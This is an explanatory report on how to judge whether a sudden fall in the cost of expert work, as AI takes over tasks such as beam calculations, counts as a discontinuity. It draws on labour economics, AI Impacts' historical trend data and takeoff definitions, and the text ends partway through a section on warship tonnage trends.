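# When does a sudden fall in the cost of expert work count as a discontinuity?

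## What expert work costs, and what it means for that cost to fall

Expert work is work that most people cannot do without training, such as drafting a contract, reading a scan or checking whether a beam will hold. Since the early 2020s, AI systems have done more and more of these tasks, often at a small fraction of what a specialist charges. A discontinuity is a change in a named measure that is far larger than its earlier trend and usual scatter would predict. Whether a fall in cost is a discontinuity or a steep part of a longer change therefore depends on which measure is used and how it was moving before.

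A homeowner who wants to remove a wall might need an engineering calculation showing that a steel beam can carry the floor above. If a structural engineer charges $400 for it and a new AI tool produces the same document for a few dollars, is that a discontinuity?

The $400 is realistic. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is an OpenAI benchmark built from real professional work in 44 occupations. Its 220 published tasks were worth an average of $398 each, based on the hours a professional needs and the median wage for the occupation. The median task was worth $175; a few very long tasks raise the average. The few dollars may understate the cost of using the tool, because it pays for one run, which may not give the homeowner a correct calculation.

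In this report, the expert cost of a specialist's task is the full cost of getting it done to a stated quality, including checking and redoing, whether a person or a machine does the work. The definition includes quality because a rough sizing to see if the project is affordable and a calculation that a building inspector will accept are different products. A tool could make the rough sizing nearly free and leave the cost of the inspector's version at $400.

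Others have arrived at similar measures. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025) combines a model's accuracy with its running cost to get the expected cost of one correct solution, and compares this with the approximate cost of hiring an expert. Expert cost also includes the labour of identifying the correct solutions. OpenAI's *A scorecard for the AI age* advises finance chiefs to track the full cost of a successful outcome, because a model with cheap tokens (the units of text that AI companies bill for) may need more attempts and more human review.

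*Joules-to-GDP* (2026) splits the recorded time of an expert working without AI into reading the request, using the source files, doing the task and verifying the result. Some of the engineer's $400 therefore pays for checking, so a fair comparison has to include the cost of checking both with and without AI.

### Wages, training, running prices and first successes

Expert cost is the price of a finished task, while the engineer's wage is paid by the hour, so if better software halves the hours a task takes, expert cost falls while the wage stays the same or even rises. Wages are also a poor proxy for expert cost because, as Patwardhan and colleagues concede, median wages probably understate what their highly experienced recruits would cost on the market.

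The years of training a field requires are a barrier to entry, which is different from how much those years raise pay. *Practice Makes Perfect* (Levy Yeyati, Judzik and Barbiero, 2026) compares US earnings in the occupations most and least exposed to AI, before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Before the release, an extra year of schooling was associated with about 7.5% higher pay in the most exposed occupations. That premium then shrank by about half a percentage point, or about 7% of its earlier size, relative to the least exposed occupations. The return to an extra year of experience rose for people three years into their careers and fell for people twenty-five years in. These changes could happen without any employer changing the degree it requires.

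Technology may not change the training requirement at all. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) points out that regulation, such as occupational licensing, can set the expertise a job requires. If the inspector accepts only a licensed engineer's signature, the homeowner still needs someone with a licence, no matter how cheap the calculation behind the signature becomes.

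The price of running the tool causes the most confusion because it produces the most impressive numbers. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) reports that human workers charged an average of $24.79 a task, while running an AI agent cost $0.94 or $2.39, depending on the model. That is a saving of 90% to 96% if the agent's work is good enough, but the paper notes that people may still need to verify it.

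The GDPval figures give some idea of how much that assumption matters. On running price alone, OpenAI's GPT-5 was 474 times cheaper than the professional. Patwardhan and colleagues then supposed that an expert reviews the model's output and redoes the task whenever the output falls short. The saving on the same tasks shrank to a factor of 1.18, or 1.63 if the expert may keep asking the model for fresh attempts. The older GPT-4o was more than 5,000 times cheaper to run than the professional, but using it this way cost more than not using it. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and the ratios have surely changed since.

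The calculation behind even the smaller factor ignores catastrophic mistakes, and expert graders classed about 3% of GPT-5's losing deliverables as catastrophic. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) includes in the cost of verification both the time spent checking and the whole period in which an error sits undetected and somebody is liable for it. For a beam in a house, that period could be decades. An experienced checker can shorten it by seeing early where a design will go wrong, but such people are scarce. If their wages rise faster than their checking speeds up, verification becomes more expensive while the machine's part gets cheaper.

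A machine's first success at a task doesn't show that the task has become cheaper. Suppose a laboratory announces that its system has produced a valid beam calculation, after a week of computing and several hundred attempts that engineers sorted by hand. We would know that a machine can do the task, but not when one will do it for less than $400, which might be next month or ten years away.

### Which part of the job the machine takes

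When the cost of expert work falls, the experts' pay often does not fall with it. *Expertise* (2025), by the MIT economists Autor and Thompson, gives the most developed account of why. They define expertise as the ability to perform particular tasks. It earns a wage premium and keeps everyone who lacks it out of an occupation. Their 2026 lecture slides, also titled *Expertise*, add that it has economic value only if people will pay for the goal it serves and few people have it. A crossing guard and an air traffic controller both prevent collisions, but median pay in the United States is $36,370 a year for the guard and $137,380 for the controller, because the controller could do the guard's job but not vice versa.

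In their model, an occupation is a bundle of tasks, and each worker must be able to do every task that machines don't. The hardest remaining task therefore determines who qualifies for the job. Automating the easy tasks doesn't change who qualifies, but workers spend more of the day on the hard ones. If a machine takes over the hardest tasks instead, people who could not have done the job before can now qualify.

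Their main example is a pair of clerical jobs that looked alike in 1980. Both were full of routine work that computers later absorbed.

| Occupation | US jobs, 1980 | US jobs, 2018 | Real hourly pay, 1980 | Real hourly pay, 2018 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

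The routine part of accounting clerks' work was mostly the easy part. Software took over the filing and arithmetic, leaving the clerks with reconciliations that required someone who understood the accounts. Their pay rose 39% and employment fell 32%. For inventory clerks, the routine work of tracking stock and computing prices was the part that had required training. Scanners and databases took over that work, leaving counting and shelving. Pay fell 13% and employment grew 175%. Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Real Impact of Automation on Jobs* (2025), reporting on a talk by Autor, describes a similar change in taxi driving. Once drivers no longer had to know the routes and the busy corners, many more people could do the job, and employment soared while wages stagnated.

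Counting how many of a job's tasks a machine can do would miss this. Autor and Thompson's *Beyond Job Displacement* compares a change in the number of tasks to a shift in demand. More tasks mean more work to do, so pay and employment rise together. It compares a change in the expertise required to a shift in supply, which moves pay and employment in opposite directions. The same task can also count as expert in one job and inexpert in another. Proofreading, for example, is a chore for a professor but the core skill of an editorial assistant.

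Autor and Thompson tested whether this holds beyond the two kinds of clerk, using 303 US occupations between 1980 and 2018. They scored the expertise of each task by how rare and specialised the words in its description are. Where required expertise rose, wages tended to rise and employment to fall. But the relationship is loose, since by the slides' figures, changes in expertise account for only about 4% of the otherwise unexplained variation in wage changes and about 2% for employment. In a footnote, Autor and Thompson acknowledge another possible explanation for the accounting clerks, which is that productivity rose so far that firms had all the bookkeeping they wanted and needed fewer clerks. Their model excludes this by assuming that demand for an occupation's output grows more than in proportion as its price falls.

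Their data also stop before generative AI. For the years since, King's College London's *Study identifies key elements which determine impact of AI on jobs* (2026) summarises work by Bouke Klein Teeselink and Daniel Carey on hundreds of millions of job postings in 39 countries. After ChatGPT's release, postings fell by 6.1% on average in occupations with many tasks open to automation. Wages rose where AI could take over the routine parts of a job and fell where it could take over the specialised parts. Hosseini and Lichtinger's *Generative AI and Occupational Entry Barriers* (2026) finds only that advertised wages do not rise where automation lowers the expertise required. Both findings fit the framework's ordering, but only Klein Teeselink and Carey's shows pay falling as expertise becomes cheaper.

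In the beam case, the effect on engineers depends on what else they do. At a small firm that mostly does beam calculations, the calculation is the expert task. Without it, the job is measuring the opening and filling in a form, which a competent builder could do. For an engineer who designs hospitals, the same calculation is a chore, and the tool frees an afternoon. Autor and Thompson make the same distinction between junior programmers, whose core skill AI now supplies, and senior ones, who lose only the tedious part of their work. Expert cost can fall in both situations while pay goes down in one and up in the other, so pay doesn't reliably show whether expert cost has fallen.

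### From ability to social effect

Several steps separate a better tool from a changed society, and people who argue about whether AI has caused a discontinuity are often looking at different steps.

| Link | In the beam case |
| --- | --- |
| Technical ability | Share of the tool's calculations that an engineer would pass |
| Cost of the task | Dollars per calculation that an inspector will accept |
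| Use | Share of renovations that rely on the tool |
| Total output | Renovations finished in a year |
| Effects on society | Engineers' pay, house prices, floors that collapse |

A sudden change at one link need not cause a sudden change at the next. Ability can rise suddenly while expert cost barely falls, if most of the money goes on checking. Expert cost can fall suddenly while use grows slowly, because builders have not heard of the tool or insurers will not cover it. And even if every builder used the tool, few additional walls might be removed if a shortage of builders is limiting renovations.

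Hosseini and Lichtinger roughly estimated one such delay using a model in which AI shortens the time it takes to retrain from one occupation to another, by different amounts for different pairs of occupations. In the long run, this reduces wage inequality between occupations by about 9%. Only about 80% of that reduction happens within nine years, because people change occupations slowly even when changing has become easier. The model leaves out how fast employers adopt AI, so the real delay could well be longer.

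Conversely, a gradual change upstream can produce an abrupt one downstream. In Autor and Thompson's model, automation steadily takes over harder tasks. Wages in an occupation rise as automation approaches its last expert task, because the machines make the remaining experts more productive. When a small further advance automates that task, anyone can do the work that is left, so many new workers enter and pay drops sharply. This is a threshold crossing, in which a smooth change passes a point where outcomes switch. In practice the drop would probably be more gradual, because the model assumes that newcomers need no time to retrain.

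This is why the homeowner's question is hard to answer from the two prices alone. Even to judge the cost of the task, we also need to know what it takes to check the tool's output and what the calculation cost in the years before the tool appeared. Suppose ordinary engineering software had already cut the calculation's cost from $2,000 to $400 over a decade. A fall in expert cost to $300 over the next two years would continue the old trend, but a fall to $10 in the same time would be far outside it.

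## Jumps, changes of slope and crossed thresholds

If the cost of a beam calculation fell from $400 to $10 in two years, it would be far below the old trend. A builder planning five years ahead would want to know whether the cost had dropped once and gone back to falling slowly, or had begun to fall faster for good, but those two prices alone don't show which.

### Four kinds of change, in numbers

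The figures below are invented. Under the old trend, the cost of a calculation falls by about 15% a year, enough to take it from $2,000 to $400 in a decade. In every row, the calculation costs $400 in year 0.

| Series | Year −2 | Year −1 | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old trend continues | $554 | $471 | $400 | $340 | $289 | $246 | $209 |
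| Jump | $554 | $471 | $400 | $68 | $58 | $49 | $42 |
| Change of slope | $554 | $471 | $400 | $200 | $100 | $50 | $25 |
| Steep but smooth | $1,600 | $800 | $400 | $200 | $100 | $50 | $25 |
| Threshold crossing: cost | $554 | $471 | $400 | $340 | $289 | $246 | $209 |
| Threshold crossing: jobs with a calculation | 4% | 5% | 5% | 7% | 81% | 86% | 88% |

A jump is a one-off shift in the level of a measure, after which the old rate of change may resume. Here the cost drops to a fifth of what the trend would give, then goes on falling by 15% a year. At that rate, a fall to a fifth takes about ten years, so the cost stays about ten years ahead of the old trend.

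A change of slope is a lasting change in the rate at which a measure improves. In year 1 it looks less impressive than the jump, because the calculation costs $200 rather than $68. By year 4 the calculation is cheaper than it would be after the jump, and by year 10 it would cost about 40 cents, against $16 after the jump. A cost can also do both, dropping at once and then falling faster than before.

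The steep but smooth series has the same prices after year 0 as the change of slope, but its cost was already halving every year before then, so anyone who had followed it would have expected $25 by year 4. Somebody who started collecting prices in year 0 could not tell the two series apart. One new price isn't enough to tell a jump from a change of slope either, since $200 in year 1 might be followed by $170 in year 2 (a jump) or $100 (a change of slope).

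Describing a threshold crossing takes two data series, because a smooth change in one causes an abrupt change in the other. Suppose a builder can skip the calculation by fitting an oversized standard beam, which costs $300 more in steel but which the inspector accepts without a calculation. The calculation gets 15% cheaper each year. Between years 1 and 2 its cost drops below $300, and its use jumps from 7% to 81%, even though the cost fell no faster than usual.

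Climate scientists use a similar idea. The National Academies' *Introduction to Abrupt Changes in the Earth's Climate* calls a change abrupt when the climate crosses a threshold and moves to a new state faster than whatever pushed it there. Its analogy is a ball resting in one of two cups on a tilting track. After a slight tilt the ball settles back where it was, but a larger tilt rolls it into the other cup, where it stays even after the pressure on the track is gone. Something similar could happen with beams. If steel merchants stop stocking oversized beams once builders have switched, builders won't return to them when the price of calculations later rises.

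The National Research Council's *Abrupt Impacts of Climate Change* (2013) separates abrupt climate changes from abrupt impacts, which gradual climate change can also cause. It gives the Antarctic ozone hole as an example of an unforeseen threshold. Industrial chemicals had been adding chlorine to the atmosphere for years. The hole appeared within a few years of chlorine becoming more concentrated than nitrogen oxides in the lower polar stratosphere.

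AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* argues that thresholds should rarely cause jumps in things people care about. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can.) If guns became a hundred times more useful once their bullets went faster than 500 metres a second, makers whose guns manage 100 metres a second would spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to get there. Bullet speed might jump, but value for money would not, because the better gun would also cost far more.

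AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, says this is theory and it doesn't know how well the evidence supports it. Nuclear weapons fit, since explosive power per kilogram jumped while destruction per dollar did not obviously do so. But the argument also depends on somebody knowing where the threshold is and being able to aim for it. A company that sells software to builders might know about the $300 of steel, but the makers of a general-purpose AI system probably don't, and their customers could cross thresholds like this one without anyone planning it.

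### Why the mathematical definition doesn't settle it

In mathematics, a cost C is continuous at a time t₀ if for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that C(t) differs from C(t₀) by less than ε whenever t is within δ of t₀. In other words, you can keep the change in cost below any amount you choose by looking at a short enough stretch of time around t₀. A discontinuity is a time when this fails.

Nobody can tell from real data whether a price curve is smooth or broken. If a survey gives one price for January and another for the following January, either kind of curve can run through both points. The same is true of weekly or hourly prices, because every series of measurements has gaps between readings.

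A company's list price stays the same until the company changes it, so its graph moves in steps, and a 1% discount is as much a discontinuity as a 99% one. The ability of the best AI model on sale also changes in steps, because companies release models one at a time.

A continuous change can still be steep. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, which collects meanings of AI "takeoff", the period in which AI becomes very powerful, records the objection that a function can be continuous without being gradual. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* illustrates this with Mount Everest, where any two spots a millimetre apart are at nearly the same height but nobody would want to ski down. The takeoff that the essay discusses could happen without a single large step. In Tom Davidson's forecast, AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being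 able to do all of them.

More frequent data can make a break disappear while leaving the change just as remarkable. The jump in the table took the cost from $400 to $68 in a year. Monthly prices might show twelve equal falls of about 14%, with no break anywhere, compared with falls of 1.3% a month on the old trend. Comparing the rate of change with the earlier trend gives the same result however often prices are recorded.

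AI Impacts counts a technological discontinuity when a particular advance pushes some measure of progress substantially above what one would expect from extrapolating the past. This definition leaves the choice of how to extrapolate to judgement, which can go badly wrong. As *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* points out, technology advanced much faster between 1800 and 1900 than in the century before. Someone extrapolating from the eighteenth century would have underestimated progress in the nineteenth and called the Industrial Revolution a discontinuity. Someone extrapolating from a longer period might see it as part of a single acceleration running through all of history.

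Measures that start from zero need separate treatment. On the first day of production, the number of Xootr scooters in the world went from zero to one, which at the previous rate of progress was infinitely many years' worth in a day. AI Impacts regards such cases as common and uninteresting. It argues that if a new thing matters, it will usually also show up in some broader measure that people were already improving. The number of beam calculations done by AI also started from zero, but the cost of expert work is a broader measure because it already had a value when only people did the work.

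### One cost, several verdicts

In the table's change-of-slope example, the cost had been falling by 15% a year, then halved every year for four years, ending at $25 instead of the $209 that the old trend would have given. This is a discontinuity if the term means a change far larger than the trend and its usual scatter, but other definitions in use lead to different answers.

AI Impacts' definition of a discontinuity requires a particular advance, so whether the fall counts depends on what caused the four halvings. If one invention caused all four, the fall clearly counts. If a dozen small improvements produced each year's halving, no single improvement contributed very much, even though the cost ended up at about an eighth of what it would have been on trend.

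The AI researcher Paul Christiano focuses more on what happens just before the big change. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* quotes his definition of a slow takeoff, in which world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Output of 100, 119, 141, 168, 200 and 400 in successive years would meet this definition, while Christiano would call a takeoff with output of 100, 103, 106, 109 and 218 fast. Even a slow takeoff is quick by ordinary standards, since doubling in four years means growing by 19% a year.

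Christiano expects the slow version because a worse form of a technology is usually easier to build, and a worse form of very powerful AI would already change the world a great deal. So very powerful AI should come before incredibly powerful AI, probably by years. People usually mean this when they say that Christiano expects continuous progress.

If we apply this idea to one task instead of world output, the fall in the beam calculation's cost counts as continuous. Builders could buy calculations at $200, $100 and $50, for about a year each, before they could buy one at $25. The fall would not count as continuous if the tool had produced useless calculations until the year it produced good ones for $25. Some products do develop that way. AI Impacts mentions that half a word processor is not a useful step towards a whole one, and an inspector would reject a calculation that leaves out one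 of the loads. But an engineer who can spot the missing load might still find the draft useful, which would be an intermediate use of the kind Christiano expects.

People who argue about AI also use "discontinuity" for three properties that can occur separately: a break from the earlier curve, a steep curve, and a short elapsed time. In this example, the cost breaks from its earlier curve and then falls steeply over four years. Whether four years is short depends on what people need to do in that time. The steep but smooth series has the same slope over the same four years but no break. A cost that went from falling 1% a year to falling 4% a year would have a break, but the fall would be neither steep nor quick.

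In management research, "discontinuity" usually refers to what happens to the older technology. Tushman and Anderson gave the standard definition in 1986, which Rothaermel and Hill (2005) quote in *Technological Discontinuities and Complementary Assets* as an advance so significant that "no increase in scale, efficiency, or design" can make older technologies competitive. An engineer with ordinary software can't reach $25 by working more efficiently, because an hour of the engineer's time costs more than that. By this definition, the fall is a technological discontinuity, and so is the steep but smooth one, even though its trend never broke.

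A cost series can also break without any new technology. Suppose the city started letting inspectors accept a page from a standard table of beam sizes, and the cost fell from $400 to $68 overnight.

Tushman and Anderson divided these discontinuities by their effect on skills. A competence-enhancing discontinuity builds on what people in the industry already know, while a competence-destroying one requires new skills and makes the old ones obsolete. If the beam tool needs an engineer to describe the house properly and catch its mistakes, it enhances the engineer's competence. If a builder can use it after a morning's instruction, it destroys the competence of a firm that did little besides the work the tool now does. *Technological Discontinuities and Industrial Dynamics* (1996), a doctoral thesis mainly about machine tools, defines a discontinuity as a substantial change in the skills required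 to design and produce a product. A shift in price relative to performance often results, but it isn't part of that definition.

Firms don't necessarily suffer when their skills lose their value. Rothaermel and Hill studied established firms over 26 years in four industries that had each gone through a competence-destroying change. They expected those firms, as a group, to do worse where newcomers could buy everything else they needed on the open market, and better where selling the new product required something specialised that only the established firms had. The results broadly matched these predictions.

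In one of their examples, electronic calculators didn't need servicing and sold through ordinary office shops, so the makers of electromechanical calculators had nothing left to offer. In another, drug companies had assets that biotechnology firms lacked, and formed alliances with them. An engineering firm could be in the same position as the drug companies if inspectors insist on a licensed engineer's signature.

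### Sudden for whom

In a relative sense, a change is sudden for someone if it happens in less time than they need to respond. A student halfway through an engineering degree may care whether people will still be paid to do beam calculations by graduation, and not whether there was a break in the cost curve.

For policy and public discussion, the National Academies' chapter also defines an abrupt change as one so rapid and unexpected that human or natural systems have difficulty adapting to it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom similarly classifies AI takeoff, the step from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, by how long it takes. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. According to *Redefining Fast Takeoff*, Bostrom uses real time because a slow takeoff would give humanity time to coordinate and make AI safe.

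Clock time is only a stand-in for what people can get done. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* notes that some would rather measure the work that aligning an AI system requires, though this is harder. It also describes Tobias Baumann's proposal for "political time", which adjusts clock time for how fast society is changing.

How long a response takes varies a lot. Retraining is slow, and in Hosseini and Lichtinger's model of people changing occupations, some of the effect was still to come after nine years. Software maintainers need time to repair a flaw before attackers use it. In the European Parliament's 2019–2024 term, laws took an average of 17 months if they passed at first reading and 39 months if they went to a second reading (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2024).

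Estimates of how long US regulations take to issue differ widely. The Cato Institute's *What Regulatory Ossification* puts the median time from initial notice to final publication at 401 days and argues that this isn't excessive. GAO, Congress's auditor, found an average of about four years across 16 rules, ranging from about one year to nearly fourteen. The gap is probably smaller than it looks, because a few very slow rules raise an average more than a median, GAO's 16 rules were case studies, and Cato's figure excludes any time before the initial notice.

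Suppose the cost of a beam calculation falls by 20% every month, and a legislature or agency proposes a rule when the calculation costs $400.

| When the rule is ready | Months | Cost of a calculation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US regulation, Cato's median | 13 | $22 |
| EU law, first reading | 17 | $9 |
| EU law, second reading | 39 | 7 cents |
| US regulation, GAO's average | 48 | 1 cent |

No month in this series stands out. If the cost had always fallen at this rate, there would be no jump and no change of slope. But the fall would still be sudden for a legislature working at its ordinary pace. A rule that made sense when a calculation cost $400, such as a subsidy for homeowners who can't afford one, would take effect when a calculation cost less than lunch.

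The fall in cost need not be a surprise. Legislators who trusted the trend could write a rule for $9 calculations from the start, and then 17 months would be enough time. But most people don't forecast like that. The National Research Council observes that "abrupt" is relative to our expectations, which mostly come from drawing a straight line through recent history. In the first month, $1,000 buys 2.5 calculations, and a month later it buys 3.1. A straight line through those two figures gives about 13 calculations after 17 months, but the true number would be 111.

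Response times can also shrink. US agencies may skip public comment when they have "good cause", such as an urgent crisis, according to an August 2026 GAO review. Agencies cited this exception for about 71% of the major interim final rules that GAO reviewed, most often in 2020 and 2021, during the pandemic. So agencies act faster when enough people are alarmed, but a smooth monthly decline in the cost of expert work may not cause that alarm.

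Even a change that takes decades can be abrupt for something built to last longer. The National Research Council describes an air conditioning system, sized for today's climate, that becomes inadequate well before the end of its thirty-year life. An engineering career lasts longer than that, so a slow change can be abrupt for an engineer too. A real break in a series, on the other hand, may not be sudden for anyone. If the city announced today that inspectors would accept the standard table from 2032, the cost would drop sharply that year, but every engineer in town would have had time to prepare.

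### What a prediction of sudden effects needs

People who find that a cost has fallen off its trend often go on to predict a sudden change in how much work gets done, in what specialists earn, or in how safe everyone is. The cost series alone doesn't support that prediction. Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. The expert cost of the task fell far off its earlier trend.
2. Cost was what held back use of the work.
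3. People who can newly afford the work take it up quickly.
4. Nothing later in the chain limits the result.

The conclusion is that the effects will jump. Someone who claims only that the cost series broke needs just the first premise. That premise is about the cost of expert work, so a collapse in the price of running a model isn't enough to establish it.

An invented example shows how much the other three premises matter. In one city, 1,000 households a year have a wall removed, and another 3,000 consider it and decide against it. An AI tool then cuts the cost of the calculation from $400 to $25, far below the trend. If the engineer's fee put off 300 of those 3,000 households, and the builder's bill or the dust put off the rest, the tool can add at most 300 removals a year, a rise of 30%. That rise would be a jump if all 300 households acted on the new price at once.

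If only 60 of the 300 households hear about the tool in its first year, and 60 more in each year after that, removals climb by 60 a year until they level off at 1,300. A jump in cost would then have caused a change of slope in removals. And if the city's builders have room for only 1,040 jobs a year, removals can rise by only 4%, however many households have a valid calculation. The cost series is the same in all these cases.

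A negligible rise in wall removals doesn't show that the cost stayed on its trend, because any of the last three premises could be false. Nor does a false premise prove that the effects will be gradual. The builders who switched when the calculation fell below $300 caused a jump in use, even though the cost was still on its old trend. In a case like that, the first premise is replaced by the premise that the cost has passed a threshold at which behaviour changes. The premises about what happens afterwards must still hold for the jump in use to cause a jump in anything else.

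The argument is also weaker than its four plausible premises may make it seem, because someone who is 80% sure of each, given the ones before it, should be only 41% sure that all four hold. The prediction that effects will come faster than people can respond is easier to defend, because it doesn't require a jump. If the city's builders could take on more work only by training apprentices, they might not keep up with even 60 extra walls a year.

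## Measuring a jump in years of earlier progress

The first premise of that argument is that a cost fell far below its earlier trend. One way to measure how far is to count the years the old trend would have taken to reach the same level. AI Impacts used this measure to look for jumps throughout the history of technology, from the pyramids to chess programs.

### From units of progress to years

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes how researchers collected about ninety suggested technologies that might have advanced abruptly, then looked for historical data on some measure of each, such as the longest span of any bridge. For each new data point, they estimated how fast the measure had been improving, calculated how many years of progress at that rate the new point represented, and subtracted the years that had actually passed.

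In AI Impacts' example, a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. A new development then takes it to 800. At the earlier rate, that 200-unit rise would have taken 100 years. It took 5, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts recorded every discontinuity of more than 10 years and classed those of at least 100 years as large.

Because of the subtraction, progress that only catches up with the earlier trend doesn't count. If a measure stayed flat for a century and then made the century's expected progress in a day, the jump would count as zero years.

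The arithmetic is easy, but choosing the earlier trend takes judgment. The researchers chose it by eye, usually as a straight line or an exponential curve (growth by a constant percentage a year). They kept the old trend after one surprisingly fast step and started a new, faster one after two in a row. They called a jump robust if they judged it clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend. A jump of fifty years might not qualify if the trend line was drawn through four scattered points.

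### What the search found

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) covers 38 trends. Twenty of them had at least one jump equal to more than ten years of earlier progress, and there were 88 such jumps in all. Only ten events produced a jump that was both large and robust.

Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, lists the ten:

- the Pyramid of Djoser
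- the steamship Great Eastern
- the first transatlantic telegraph cable, which failed within weeks
- its replacement eight years later
- the first non-stop transatlantic flight
- the George Washington Bridge
- the Paris Gun, a German weapon of the First World War that fired shells 25 miles into the air
- nuclear weapons
- the first intercontinental ballistic missile
- a ceramic superconductor discovered in 1987

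AI Impacts picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so it treats its figures as a loose upper bound on how often similar trends jump. In *a prior for technological discontinuities*, Nuño Sempere tried to avoid this selection bias by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology. Judging mostly from their Wikipedia entries, Sempere found "big" discontinuities in 12 of them and guessed that a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter test. That is 4 in 50, which Sempere rounds to 10%. By comparison, 32% of AI Impacts' trends had a large, robust jump. The 10% is based on one person's quick readings, but it is probably closer to the rate for an ordinary technology.

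The rate of jumps may be even lower for the cost of a single task. A commenter on Sempere's post noted that some of its categories, such as robotics, are broad and contain many technologies. A broad field is likely to have had a jump somewhere, even if jumps are rare.

A jump may also be a sign of faster progress to come. By Grace's quick count, the rate of progress changed sharply at some point in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those a sharp change coincided with a jump. The record temperature for superconductors, for example, had been rising by 0.41 kelvin a year before the 1987 discovery and rose by 5.7 kelvin a year afterwards. Grace thinks this needs checking before anyone relies on it. Where data are sparse, the first point on a steeper slope looks just like a jump, which would by itself produce some of the overlap. Still, after the cost of a beam calculation drops from $400 to $68,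 it may not go back to falling by 15% a year.

### Features, performance and value

AI Impacts sorted its measures by how close they come to what people want. A "feature" is something good that isn't the main point of the activity, like the size of a ship, while "performance" is roughly the main point.

| Kind of measure | Example | Trends | Jump of more than 10 years | Jump of at least 100 years |
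| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Product feature | Ship size | 16 | 13 (81%) | 11 (69%) |
| Technical feature | Brightest artificial light | 8 | 4 (50%) | 3 (38%) |
| Product performance | Cotton ginned per person per day | 6 | 2 (33%) | 0 |
| All other kinds | Total books produced | 8 | 1 (13%) | 1 (13%) |

The cost of expert work is closest to what AI Impacts calls a value proxy, a measure that takes account of costs as well as performance. AI Impacts studied only three of these, including the real price of books and the cost-effectiveness of explosives, and found no jump in any of them. This agrees with the group's theory that value for money should jump less than technical performance. But even if value proxies jumped as often as the 38 trends in general, there would be about a one in ten chance that none of the three did. Grace adds that value proxies were especially hard to measure,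 so the researchers could have missed jumps.

The difference between product features and product performance is based on more trends, though not many more. If the labels made no difference, a gap at least this wide would appear by chance about one time in twenty. That estimate assumes the trends are independent, which they aren't, because four of the 38 track the heights of tall structures and the Empire State Building is a jump in all four. People who suggest trends may also notice an enormous ship more readily than a sudden improvement in something less visible.

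Two cases make the pattern easier to believe. AI Impacts estimates that the first transatlantic telegraph, in 1858, came 2,085 years ahead of the previous trend for a 140-character message. But the cable took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship would have been faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words. Penicillin caused no sudden fall in US deaths from syphilis. It was much less unpleasant to take than the previous drug, but treatment had already been improving so fast that even the cost of treatment, counting the unpleasantness, doesn't look clearly discontinuous.

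A narrow measure is more likely to show a jump because it leaves out whatever the new technology does badly. The price of running an AI model, for example, leaves out the cost of checking and redoing the model's work. A sudden fall in that price is therefore weaker evidence of a sudden fall in the cost of expert work than it seems.

### Years early for a falling cost

AI Impacts' example adds a fixed number of units a year, which works badly for costs. If the cost of a beam calculation has been falling by $20 a year from $400, it will reach zero in 20 years. On that trend no fall can be worth more than 20 years of progress, whether the new price is a dollar or a cent. It makes more sense to use a logarithmic scale, on which every halving counts the same:

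years early = ln(old cost ÷ new cost) ÷ ln(yearly factor) − years elapsed

The yearly factor is the number the cost was divided by each year under the old trend. For a cost falling by 5% a year, it is 1 ÷ 0.95, or about 1.0526. An overnight halving therefore arrives ln 2 ÷ ln 1.0526, or about 13.5, years early. If the cost had been falling 13-fold a year, the same halving would arrive ln 2 ÷ ln 13, or about 0.27, years early (about three months).

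*The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates that the price of a given level of AI performance falls about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year, a range that easily includes thirteen-fold. An overnight halving would be about seven months early at the slowest of these rates and about five weeks early at the fastest. Two people who agree on the size of a price drop could therefore differ by half a year on how early it came, if they assume different rates.

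AI Impacts' cut-offs make little sense when a price is falling this fast. On the 5%-a-year trend, a sudden cut of about 40% is enough for a ten-year discontinuity. On the 13-fold-a-year trend, the price would have to fall about 140-billion-fold overnight, from $400 to a few billionths of a dollar for the same calculation, so in practice no price cut could count.

This might suggest that the measure is blind in fast fields, but I think that is only partly right.

 

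The number of years early measures how much longer a builder would have waited for the lower price on the old trend. If that price was due in three months anyway, "three months early" is the correct answer. The cut-offs are a problem, though, because AI Impacts chose them for trends that run over centuries. The number also leaves out how long people take to adapt, and an engineer needs as long to retrain in a fast field as in a slow one. It helps to give the earlier rate and the gap from the trend along with the years, as in "half the expected price, or three months early on a trend of 13-fold a year". Whether such a gap is larger than the usual scatter is a separate question.

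The earlier trend should also be the trend in the cost of expert work. Suppose engineers did all beam calculations until this year, and the cost of a calculation fell by 5% a year while the price of running AI models fell 13-fold a year. If an AI tool now halves the full cost of an acceptable calculation, the drop comes 13.5 years early on the earlier trend, because builders were paying for engineers, not models. Once machines do most of the work, later halvings might be only a few months early, provided checking gets cheaper as fast as running the models does. So the measure still works when machines first take over a task from people.

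### How the choice of trend decides the verdict

The size of a jump in years depends heavily on the curve used for earlier progress, as with Royal Navy warships. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* (2019) uses the tonnage of the navy's largest class of warship from 1637 to 1876. Measured against a straight line up to 1804 and an exponential curve after that, tonnage jumped by more than ten years of progress eleven times. The biggest jump was 77 years, for HMS Warrior, an iron-hulled ship of 1860.

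A hyperbola also fits the data well:

tonnage = (1 ÷ (c × year + d))^(1/3)

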